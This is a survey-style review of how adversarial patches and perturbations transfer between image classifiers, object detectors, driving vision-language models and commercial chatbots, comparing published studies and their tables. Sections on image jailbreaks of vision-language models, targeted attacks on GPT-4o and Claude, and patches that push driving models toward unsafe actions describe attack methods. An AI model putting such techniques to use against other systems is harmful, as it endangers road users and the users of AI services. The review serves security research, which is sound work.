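Plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches in the same test left the unseen detectors with average scores of 74 to 76, so covering part of the image was not the main cause of the lower scores. The patch made on YOLO v2 reduced scores to between 2 and 8 on other versions of YOLO, and to 16 on Faster R-CNN and 21 on SSD, which have different designs. All eight detectors were convolutional. Results also depended heavily on the source model, with an average score on unseen detectors of 9 for patches made on YOLO v2 and 48 for those made on a small version of YOLO v3.

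Altered copies of one network can probably replace only a limited number of independent networks. The copies share weights, so their private components overlap. In the toy example, this overlap limits the gain from adding more copies. Huang and colleagues compared their patches only with others made on a single detector, so it is not known how many real source models the technique can replace.

### Slightly robust source models

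Attackers can also choose a source model with fewer quirks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared targeted perturbations made with either an ordinary or an adversarially trained ResNet50 as the only source model. They used 1,000 photographs, gave each a random target label, and allowed changes of up to 16 units on the 255-unit scale.

The table shows the percentage of photographs that unseen models assigned to the target label. The robustness level is the maximum length of the perturbations used in adversarial training, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack's perturbations can reach a length of about 24 on that scale, so a network trained at level 0.1 is only slightly robust. CLIP, in the last row, matches pictures with short written descriptions.

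| Unseen model | Ordinary source, cross-entropy loss | Ordinary source, logit loss | Robust source (0.1), logit loss | Robust source (1), logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 40.5 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG16 | 9.6 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| ResNet50V2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ViT | 0.8 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

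Even the ordinary ResNet50 produced far more targeted transfer than the single source models of 2016, which gave at most 5%. Part of the improvement comes from the loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the target's logit is proportional to one minus the target's probability, so it shrinks as that probability approaches one. The logit loss raises the target's logit directly, with a gradient that stays constant. Changing only the loss raised success on VGG16 from 9.6% to 40.0%. The usual patch objective is a form of cross-entropy, so it has the same weakness.

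Using a slightly robust source model then nearly doubled the success rate on VGG16, to 78.8%, and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. These results contradict the claim that targeted transfer requires several source models, at least for perturbations. The experiments had no random-noise control, but noise would rarely produce one chosen label out of a thousand.

Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to the features the networks use. An ordinary network relies partly on non-robust features, many of which seem to be specific to that network. Training against tiny changes makes the network rely less on them, so its gradients depend more on features that other networks also use. In the toy example, this corresponds to shortening the private part.

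Beyond a certain point, stronger adversarial training of the source model makes attacks transfer less well. A very robust source model ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack made on it leaves these features unchanged. Attacks on convolutional networks were most successful when the source model's robustness level was about 0.1. Attacks on transformers needed a higher level, and the best source for CLIP in the table was trained at level 1.

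To test this explanation, the researchers altered one picture until the source network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated picture. They checked whether an unseen network also responded similarly to the two pictures. Across 9,900 pairs, the average cosine similarity between VGG16's responses was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 at level 0.1 and 0.33 at level 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to a peak of 0.21 before falling to 0.09. A slightly robust network therefore shares more of its internal features with other networks, as the explanation predicts.

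Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet50 did not transfer to adversarially trained networks, but success rose as the source model became more robust. This may help explain why the ImageNet-Patch patches, which were made on three ordinary networks, almost never produced the target label on adversarially trained networks.

The attacker can skip the adversarial training because Springer and colleagues used robust networks that anyone can download. But they fitted each perturbation to one photograph, so their results may not carry over to a universal patch. They also did not test ensembles of slightly robust models, which they expect to do even better.

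### Limiting patches to natural-looking features

Another way to avoid relying on one model's quirks is to restrict the patch to pictures that a generative model can produce. A generative model is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture $G(z)$. The attacker adjusts $z$ instead of the patch's individual colours and uses $G(z)$ as the patch. This mostly rules out fine patterns that affect one classifier but look like nothing in particular, while still allowing shapes and textures that many classifiers recognise.

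*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) applies this idea to face recognition. The paper adapts existing transfer methods from perturbations to patches, identifies problems with them, and proposes generative models as a remedy. It also argues that SemanticAdv, an earlier generative attack, is not the best choice for patches, although the SemanticAdv paper claimed better transfer in its own setting.

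*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* uses the BigGAN generator to make targeted universal patches that cover a sixteenth of the picture. The researchers compared seven ways of making patches on ResNet50, with 250 patches for each. The pixel-by-pixel method of Brown and colleagues gave the lowest confidence in the target label. So limiting patches to what a generator can draw doesn't necessarily weaken them, perhaps because the generator makes the search easier. But the researchers optimised all of these patches on ResNet50 itself, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer. They used an ensemble when they attacked unseen models.

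### Pasted objects and written words

The generated patches can reveal which natural objects mislead a classifier. One patch that made ResNet50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which led the researchers to paste a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. ResNet50 labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence and the altered one "fly" with 97% confidence.

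Nobody optimised the pixels of the traffic light, but the idea came from a patch optimised on ResNet50, which was also the model tested, so the example is not evidence of transfer. Other classifiers trained on ImageNet may have learned the same association between coloured circles and flies, in which case the traffic light would mislead them too. The paper also lists three earlier methods for finding such objects and marks none of them as having demonstrated transfer.

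Objects chosen without such guidance have very little effect. When the researchers pasted in randomly chosen photographs of the target class, ResNet50's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%, and with patches cut from the centre of such photographs it was 0.18%. Spreading the confidence evenly over 1,000 labels would give each 0.1%. The attacker still needs some way to find the unusual objects that work, and optimisation on one model found the traffic light.

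A written word can work as a patch without optimisation if the target model can recognise text in images. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack is targeted and uses no source model, so joint optimisation isn't necessary for every patch that changes a model's output. It works because CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs is much less likely to associate an object with its written name.

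### Adjusting the source models to the target

If an attacker can query the target, its answers can show which source models to rely on. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, give each of $N$ source models a weight $w_i$ and compute the perturbed image

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on model $i$, the weights add up to 1, and $x$ must stay within 16 units of the original picture at every colour value. The attack proceeds as follows:

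1. Set all the weights to $1/N$, make a perturbed image and send it to the target.
2. If the target does not give the chosen label, pick one source model. Make one image with its weight slightly raised and another with its weight slightly lowered, and send both.
3. Keep the weights of whichever image came closer to the chosen label on the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other source models until an image succeeds or the queries run out.

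With 20 source models, the first image produced the chosen label on VGG-19 in 54% of cases. This is the result of ordinary joint optimisation, since the weights are still equal and the target has given no feedback. Success reached 96% within 50 queries. On 1,000 pictures, the attack needed an average of three queries for VGG-19 and about two each for DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, where it succeeded more than 99% of the time. In all these rates, a picture counts as a success if any of the images sent to the target worked.

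With feedback, the attacker no longer has to finish the attack in advance, and the target is no longer an unseen model. But the attack still needs many source models. With only one, its weight is always 1, so the attacker has nothing to adjust and every query would use the same image. Cai and colleagues list the need for a diverse ensemble as a limitation of their method. Their attack succeeded more often as they increased the number of source models from 4 to 10 and then to 20.

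The toy example suggests why diversity matters. If the target's private part is perpendicular to those of all the source models, a patch with weights $w_i$ scores $1/\sqrt{1+9\sum w_i^2}$ on the target. Equal weights give the highest possible score, so feedback cannot help. Now suppose there are 20 source models and the target's private part has a cosine of 0.5 with that of one of them. Equal weights give a score of 1.02, but raising that model's weight from 5% to 60% increases the score to 1.78. The queries help the attacker find the source models that most resemble the target.

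The 20 source models included VGG-13, a version of VGG-16, two DenseNets and ResNeXt-101, all close relatives of the three targets. The set of four contained no DenseNet or ResNeXt, so part of the larger sets' advantage may come from including models that more closely resemble the targets, rather than from the number of models.

Cai and colleagues also tested targets that returned only a label. They ran the search against VGG-19, saved the images from each step, and tried them in order on six other classifiers. On five of these, almost all the attacks eventually succeeded. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% with the whole sequence. Only one of the 20 source models was a transformer.

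All of these attacks fitted a perturbation to one picture. Someone making a universal patch could adjust the weights in the same way, but would need more queries to test each version on many pictures before printing it. The patch could also overfit to the one target that supplied the feedback.

### Diversity by other means

A defender of the strong claim can reply that many of these methods add the kind of diversity that an ensemble would supply. Huang and colleagues create many versions of one network. Springer and colleagues randomly resize and shift the picture during optimisation, even with an ordinary source model, and their robust networks were trained on perturbed pictures. The generated patches depend on BigGAN, and some versions of the method also use a classifier to make the patch look unlike the target class. If that classifier is a different model from the one under attack, it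 is a second source model by the definition used here. CAAP's single-source palmprint patches also relied on an auxiliary network.

The reply is right about query-adjusted ensembles and methods that use a second classifier. It is weaker on altered copies and robust training, because the attacker needs only one network for either. If every technique that suppresses a model's quirks counts as an ensemble, the strong claim becomes true by definition. Universal perturbations remain a difficulty even then, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one unaltered network. The only variety came from the images, and every universal attack needs varied images.

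The defender has better support for a narrower claim about targeted universal patches. *BB-Patch* and Ji and colleagues measured wrong answers of any kind on unseen classifiers, and Huang and colleagues measured missed detections. The targeted patches made with BigGAN on one model were tested only on that model. Springer and colleagues achieved targeted transfer from a single source model, but their perturbations could change every pixel and each had to work on only one photograph. A targeted universal patch has to produce the chosen label on any picture while changing only a small part of it, so it may depend more on having several source models.

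## Evidence from object detectors and vision-language models

An object detector returns boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. It discards boxes with low confidence, and where several boxes overlap, non-maximum suppression keeps only the most confident one. Most patches for detectors are designed to hide a person, and they succeed if no confident "person" box remains, whatever else the detector finds. They are therefore more like untargeted attacks on classifiers than targeted ones. Tests on detectors can show whether a patch needs several source models to transfer at all, but they give little evidence about targeted transfer.

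A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attack's difficulty depends on the answer the attacker wants. A driving model chooses among a few actions, so it will sometimes choose the attacker's action by mistake, but a model is far less likely to write a long answer to a harmful request by mistake.

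Detector studies measure an attack's success by average precision (AP) or by mAP, the mean of AP over object classes. A lower score means a stronger attack. Some studies compare detections with human labels and others with the detector's own output on unpatched images, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Patches made on one detector

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, made a patch using each of eight detectors and tested every patch on all eight. Seven were versions of YOLO, which finds and labels objects in a single pass. The eighth was Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. Their method, TriPatch, lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, moves the boxes away from the real person, and interferes with non-maximum suppression.

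The heading of their results table contradicts the accompanying text on which axis shows the source detector, so the table below gives averages that include both directions. It covers INRIA (pedestrian photographs) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes). Unpatched detectors would score 100 because the reference is their own output.

| Source and tested detector | INRIA, average mAP | MS-COCO, average mAP |
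|---|---|---|
| Same YOLO version | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Faster R-CNN for both | 28.4 | 8.3 |
| Two different YOLO versions | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| One YOLO version and Faster R-CNN | 25.0 | 16.5 |

Patches trained on a single YOLO version worked almost as well on other YOLO versions as on the one they were trained on. Detection scores were about twice as high when patches were transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but the patches still removed most detections. On INRIA, Faster R-CNN was hard to attack even with patches trained on it, so the difference between families may partly be due to that detector being harder to attack.

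Yan and colleagues report no control patch. Huang and colleagues also used each detector's own output as the reference, and in their tests plain and random patches left average scores of 74 to 76. If those patches were similar in size to TriPatch, covering the person would explain only a small part of TriPatch's effect.

Transfer also depends on direction. On INRIA, the average was 14.4 in one direction between YOLO and Faster R-CNN and 35.5 in the other, but the table's heading and the text conflict on which is which. If the heading is right, patches made on YOLO worked better on Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own patch did, whereas if the text is right, Faster R-CNN was harder to fool whichever detector the patch came from.

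*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) has a better control but tests transfer only within the YOLO series. The method scatters 256 points over a square and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point, which produces a pattern like military splinter camouflage. The palette is fixed, so the optimiser adjusts only the points' 512 coordinates, compared with 196,608 values for an ordinary patch of 256 by 256 pixels.

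The researchers optimised these patterns on YOLOv10b alone, using computer-generated pictures of people, and covered all of each person's clothes with them. The control patterns had the same palettes and number of points, but the points were in random positions. On YOLOv10b, AP was 0.59 to 0.70 with the controls and 0.26 to 0.29 with the optimised patterns. Across models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, the optimised patterns lowered AP by an average of 0.37 more than the controls did.

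The controls covered the same clothes with the same colours, so the extra loss must come from the positions of the points. This is good evidence that one source model can be enough for transfer within a family. The drop ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s, which is closely related to the source model. But the drop on YOLOv9s was almost as large, at 0.50, so the version number is a poor predictor of how well a pattern will transfer.

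The large effect also depended on the setting. When the researchers pasted the same patterns onto people in MS-COCO photographs as ordinary patches, AP fell by only 0.04 to 0.07 more than with the controls. They advise caution about the transfer results because every pattern came from YOLOv10b. They describe the YOLO versions as different detector families, but they tested no detector outside the YOLO series.

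### Balancing several source detectors

With several source detectors, the optimiser may concentrate on one and neglect the others. *DOEPatch* tries to prevent this by changing the weight of each detector during optimisation. Let $L_i(p)$ be a loss that rises with detector $i$'s confidence in its "person" boxes when patch $p$ is present. With $K$ source detectors, the objective is

$$\min_p \max_w \left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(p) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2\right]$$

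where the weights $w_i$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and change the patch's colours to lower the weighted loss.
2. Keep the patch fixed and move weight towards the detectors with the highest losses, which are the ones the patch fools least.

The constant $\gamma$ controls how far the weights can move from equal values. Suppose two detectors have losses of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 10$, the weights that maximise the expression are 0.53 and 0.47, so the result is close to an ordinary average. With $\gamma = 1$ they are 0.8 and 0.2, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ they are 1 and 0, so only the less affected detector counts. *DOEPatch* uses 0.1, but it limits how much the weights change in each round, which makes sudden switches between detectors less likely.

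For a patch made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, this adjustment gave only slightly better results than equal weights. It mattered more for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which differ more in design. The researchers tried five fixed weightings for that pair, but one optimisation did not converge and the others overfitted. One weighting produced a patch that resembled one made on Faster R-CNN alone, and another produced a patch that resembled one made on YOLOv3 alone.

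*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* also adjusts the weights in its method, AdvAD, but apparently in the opposite direction. Its formula subtracts from each weight an amount that grows with that detector's loss, which reduces the influence of the detectors that the patch fools least. Removing the adjustment changed mAP by less than half a point on each of the three detectors tested. Adjusting the weights may therefore help with some difficult pairs, but transfer does not generally require it.

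### Does adding a detector improve transfer?

*DOEPatch* is one of the few patch studies to compare patches made on one, two and three detectors with a similar method. The table shows the AP (%) of two unseen detectors, YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone. The Faster R-CNN among the source detectors has a VGG16 backbone.

| Patch | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 90.5 |
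| Random noise | 91.7 | 83.4 |
| Plain blue | 90.9 | 85.9 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 86.6 | 78.2 |
| Made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 44.1 | 72.0 |
| Made on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Made on all three | 70.9 | 75.0 |

Each patch made on two detectors transferred better than patches made on either detector alone. This supports the claim that joint optimisation helps. The gain was small when one source was already good. Adding YOLOv3 to YOLOv2 lowered AP by 5 points on YOLOv4 and by 2 on Faster R-CNN.

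The patch made on all three source detectors was less effective than the one made on YOLOv2 alone, by 21 points on YOLOv4 and by 1 on Faster R-CNN. It was also less effective on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 than the patch made on those two alone, leaving YOLOv2 with an AP of 27.9% rather than 13.2% and YOLOv3 with 45.4% rather than 29.2%. On its third source, the Faster R-CNN with VGG16, it was the most effective of all the patches. Optimising a patch of the same size against a very different detector as well seems to have removed some of the features that worked on the YOLO series.

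The choice of source model therefore mattered more than the number of source models. A patch made on YOLOv3 alone lowered the AP of the unseen Faster R-CNN little more than a plain blue patch did, while one made on YOLOv2 alone lowered it by about 10 points more than random noise did. However, the table compares only one patch of each kind, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The researchers also printed the jointly optimised patches on T-shirts. Filmed from 2 to 4 metres away, the patch made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 hid its wearer from YOLOv4 in 30.6% of 160 images and from the unseen Faster R-CNN in 15.6%. They did not print any single-detector patches, so this test does not show whether joint optimisation helped.

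AdvAD provides a further comparison across more varied detectors: YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, which is single-pass like YOLOv5 but has a different design. The table gives the mAP (%) on MS-COCO and marks the detectors that were not used to make the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, made on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 (unseen) | 37.5 (unseen) |
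| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 (unseen) | 21.0 |
| AdvAD, made on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 (unseen) | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AdvAD, made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 (unseen) |
| AdvAD, made on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

Every optimised patch, including AdvPatch, which was made on only one detector, lowered the scores of unseen detectors by at least 11 points more than a plain white patch did. On Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch was as effective as the AdvAD patch made on two other detectors. On SSD, the AdvAD patch made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN lowered the score by 5 points more than AdvPatch did. The paper includes no AdvAD patch made on a single detector, so this gain may come from the second detector or from other improvements in the method.

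Detectors were not always more vulnerable to patches made on them. YOLOv5 scored 33.1% under a patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD, but only 28.2% under one made on Faster R-CNN and SSD. Adding SSD as a source alongside YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's own score by only 1.4 points. The paper reports an average score of 28.3% for the patch made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, but this average includes both source detectors, and only the SSD figure measures transfer to an unseen detector.

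### Patches for driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests patches on three models that take a view of the road as input and recommend an action in words. Dolphins uses the image encoder from CLIP, OmniDrive uses a related encoder called EVA-02, and LeapVAD uses the vision-language model Qwen-VL. The researchers made one patch on each model and tested every patch on all three models in a driving simulator.

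In one scenario, the patch was on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing, and the attack aimed to make the model recommend accelerating while someone crossed. In the other, the patch was on a motorway billboard, and the attack aimed to make the model recommend turning towards a barrier. The method used only the models' answers. As in *BB-Patch*, it estimated a gradient from small random changes to the patch. It scored each change by how close the model's answer was in meaning to a target sentence. The table shows how often (%) the models recommended the unsafe action at the pedestrian crossing.

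| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The study calculates transfer rate by dividing success on the unseen model by success on the source model, and reports averages of 0.815 at the crossing and 0.833 on the motorway. It gives a rate of 0.85 for the patch made on LeapVAD and tested on OmniDrive, but the success rates of 72.1 on OmniDrive and 71.7 on LeapVAD give 1.01. The study seems to have divided by OmniDrive's success rate with the patch made on OmniDrive. Correcting this entry in both scenarios raises the averages to 0.84 and 0.85.

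These are high rates for patches with one source model, but they may not measure the effect of the optimised pattern. The researchers recorded drives without a patch but do not report how often the models recommended the unsafe action on them. They also did not test a random patch. With so few possible actions, a patch that only disrupted a model's processing could often lead it to recommend the attacker's chosen action by chance.

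A random patch would have been an especially useful control, because some of the success may have come from placing any noisy square in that position. Each patch started as random noise, and the method tried 20 random directions in each of 150 rounds, or 3,000 in total. The patch at the crossing had 786,432 colour values, so the search covered only a small part of the possible changes.

The researchers also optimised one patch jointly on all three models. It succeeded in 64.3% of cases on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. For each model, in both scenarios, at least one patch made on a single other model succeeded more often. Joint optimisation therefore brought no visible benefit, even on the source models. The study did not test the joint patch on an unseen model, so it cannot show whether the patch would have transferred better.

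### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found much less transfer. An image jailbreak is a picture that makes a model give useful answers to harmful requests. The attacker supplies the whole image rather than a patch. The jailbreak is universal in the sense that one image should work with many requests.

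The researchers optimised each image to make every source model more likely to give the desired answer to every request in a training set. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers to new requests for how harmful and helpful they were. The study covered more than 40 vision-language models. Many came from a collection whose members differ in known ways, so they could test what happened when two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

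Images made on one model always worked on that model but transferred little or not at all to others. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the source model did not make a model more vulnerable. Safety training of the language model also made no difference.

The researchers then optimised images on three sets of eight models. Each image worked on all eight of its source models and on none of the other models. Optimising for eight models took about as many steps as optimising for one and reached the same loss. There was no sign of the trade-off from the toy example, where a patch for more models becomes weaker on each. A whole image may have room for enough patterns specific to each model to control eight models at once, so the optimiser would not have needed to find features that other models shared.

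Schaeffer and colleagues next asked how similar models must be for transfer to begin. They used models that started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights, and changed one detail of the training at a time.

- When the unseen models had received additional training data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The source model scored about 87.5%.
- When the unseen model was a later version of the source with three rounds of training instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Versions with less additional training were more vulnerable.
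- When the unseen model had first trained its connector alone, and only then the connector and language model together, there was no transfer. The source had trained both together from the start.

Finally, they attacked sets of one, two and eight of these closely related models. Transfer to the remaining model improved as the set grew, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. The exception was the model with separate connector training, where even attacks on eight models did not transfer. The sets of two already contained the models most similar to the target, so the gain from the other six did not come from adding more similar models. This is evidence that using more source models improves transfer, but only when they have enough in common with the target.

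### Why the results differ

A shared image encoder alone does not explain the results. The driving study attributes much of its transfer to similar encoders and groups Dolphins with LeapVAD on that basis, but its success rates do not follow that grouping. LeapVAD's patch worked more often on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and OmniDrive's patch worked more often on LeapVAD than Dolphins's patch did. The same was true on the motorway. The grouping appears only in the transfer rates, which divide a patch's success rate on the target model by its success rate on its source model. OmniDrive's patch worked so well on its source model that this division lowers its transfer rates substantially.

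In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models with the same encoder could still give different responses to an image because their connectors and language models processed the encoder's output differently. The failed transfer after separate connector training fits this explanation. An attack that only has to hide a pedestrian can succeed by damaging the encoder's output, and the same damage may cause errors in several language models. To obtain a long, specific answer, the attacker has to produce an encoder output that a particular connector and language model will turn into that answer.

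This difference resembles the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers. Hiding a person from a detector also works by destroying information, which helps explain why patches made for one detector often work on others. The driving attacks fall in between because they target a specific action, but there are few possible actions.

Adding source models helped with the closely related models, presumably because they had more in common. The jailbreaks made on eight varied models worked on those models but failed on others, like the toy patch for models with no shared part. For perturbations on classifiers, success kept rising as the number of sources grew to 64, so eight may have been too few for the varied vision-language models. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible.

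### Unseen models with the same backbone

A test can overstate transfer if the source and "unseen" models have the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the picture. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a car displays changing patches on a rear screen to influence the driving model of the car behind. They tested transfer by making patches on one version of the TCP driving model and using them on two others. All three versions have a ResNet-34 backbone but differ in the later layers that turn features into driving decisions, and one of the targets had extra training.

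On four routes in a simulator, one target followed the attacker's route to the end every time, and the other completed between 79% and 100% of it. After a change of patch, the targets' steering moved in the intended direction in 71% to 100% of cases. Sun and colleagues call this a black-box setting and present it as a case where a software update has made the car's model differ from the attacker's copy. The results support this limited kind of transfer but give little information about a car whose model has a different backbone.

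The rates may overstate the patches' effect for two other reasons. The attacking car watches the victim and changes the patch when the victim does not turn as intended, so the distance completed depends partly on this correction. Steering can also move in the intended direction by chance, so a patch with no effect might score around 50% on that measure. The transfer test includes no control patch for comparison.

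How different the source and target models should be in a transfer test depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. An attacker who knows which model a car uses, but not which version, needs a patch that transfers between versions, while one who doesn't know the model needs a patch that transfers between backbones. Sun and colleagues could have tested transfer between backbones, because they attacked both TCP and SimLingo, driving models with different image encoders. But their transfer results don't include a patch made on one model and tested on the other.

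## Trials on commercial systems and in the physical world

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the unseen model and know its labels, its training data and the form in which it receives pictures. Companies that sell image recognition usually disclose none of this. A company's label list may not include the attacker's target, so researchers must judge whether "kitchen appliance" counts as "toaster". Its software may also crop, shrink or compress a picture before the model receives it, which can remove a patch's fine detail.

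Printing makes patches even less effective, because printers can't reproduce every colour and a patch's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. In *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World*, Xu et al.'s shirt patterns fooled the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of digital tests but only 57% of physical ones, even though their method allowed for how cloth deforms as the wearer moves.

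A company can update its model at any time, and the update can weaken a patch that has already been printed. The ImageNet-Patch patches, for instance, were far more effective against VGG-16 than against the transformer ViT-B/16. If a company replaced VGG-16 with ViT-B/16, such a patch would lose most of its effect, even if the company didn't know the patch existed.

### An online service and a phone app

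Liu and colleagues (2016) ran the first trial of transfer to a commercial system, submitting photographs altered with perturbations to Clarifai, an online image-recognition service. They knew nothing about its model or training data and did not use its answers to build a source model. Papernot and others had earlier attacked services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but they trained a substitute model on the services' answers and had supplied the services' training data themselves.

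Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful if the service gave a label close in meaning to the target. The success rate was 18% for perturbations made using four models and 2% for those made using one. If each figure covers the 100 photographs of their laboratory tests, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The corresponding laboratory averages were 32% and 1.5%, so using four models helped less on the commercial service than in the laboratory.

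The first trial with a printed patch was much less thorough. Brown and colleagues tested their toaster sticker on Demitasse, a third-party phone app for recognising objects. They report "some transferability", but only when the patch took up a significant fraction of the image. It had to be larger than in their photograph of the banana, which they tested on VGG16, one of the models used to make the patch. They suggest that optimising the patch for printing might have improved the result.

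They give no success rate for the app and don't say whether they showed it a photograph of a real toaster, the control they used in their digital tests. This control matters more as the patch grows. When a sticker that looks somewhat like a toaster fills most of the picture, "toaster" is a reasonable answer, and a photograph of a toaster might have worked as well. They made the sticker using all five of their source models and did not try one made using a single model.

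### Commercial vision-language models

Liu and colleagues (2024) tested targeted perturbations on six commercial vision-language models. They altered each photograph until the image encoders of 12 freely available versions of CLIP all responded to it much as they did to a picture of the target, such as a cat. They then had each commercial model describe the altered photograph and used a GPT model to check whether the description mentioned the target.

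The table gives the success rates in per cent. All columns except the last are for changes of up to 16 units on the 255-unit colour scale.

| Model | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Average | Average, up to 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 52 | 91 | 89 | 97 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | 55 | 92 | 86 | 97 | 86 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 42 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 73 | 38 |
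| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 50 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 78 | 32 |
| Hunyuan | 95 | 53 | 90 | 88 | 95 | 84 | 47 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 98 | 54 | 91 | 92 | 97 | 86 | 58 |

Liu and colleagues (2024) claim success rates of over 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% on the other commercial models. However, their table shows rates above 90% on GPT-4o for only three of the five targets, and above 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for "cat". "Car" was the hardest target for every model. The table omits rates for unaltered photographs, some of which may already have contained a car or a bird.

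A stricter measure of success rejected any picture that the GPT model judged badly distorted. With changes of up to 8 units, success by this measure was above 30% for most targets. Liu and colleagues (2024) also varied the number of CLIP models, and success by the same measure again rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. This is direct evidence that extra source models help against commercial systems, at least when all the sources are versions of CLIP.

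The attack succeeded where the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed, probably because the target model only had to mention an object. The companies do not publish their encoder designs, but if some resemble CLIP, the source models were also more similar to the targets than the term "black box" suggests.

These perturbations covered whole images, were fitted to one photograph at a time, and were sent as digital files. The same measure would not suit a patch, because it would count a model as fooled even if the model correctly described a street with a picture of a cat stuck to a wall. The companies have since replaced these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

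### Published patches on real cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the result to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one such system in real driving conditions. It claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, which is true only if the partial success against the phone app doesn't count.

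*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such results extend to other cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and do not reveal which car gave which result. One car recognises STOP signs, two recognise speed limit signs and one recognises both, giving five pairs of car and sign.

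Wang and colleagues chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from detectors. All three had transferred between detectors in physical tests, and FTE had also fooled an unnamed commercial car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them and checked them on the original source models. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within 3 points of their published rates, and the rebuilt SIB exceeded its published rate.

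They then made each patch on a single source model, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and drove each car towards each patched sign three times at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The table compares the results with the transfer rates in the original papers.

| Method | Transfer rate in original paper (%) | Pairs fooled, patch made on YOLOv5 | Pairs fooled, patch made on Faster R-CNN |
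|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

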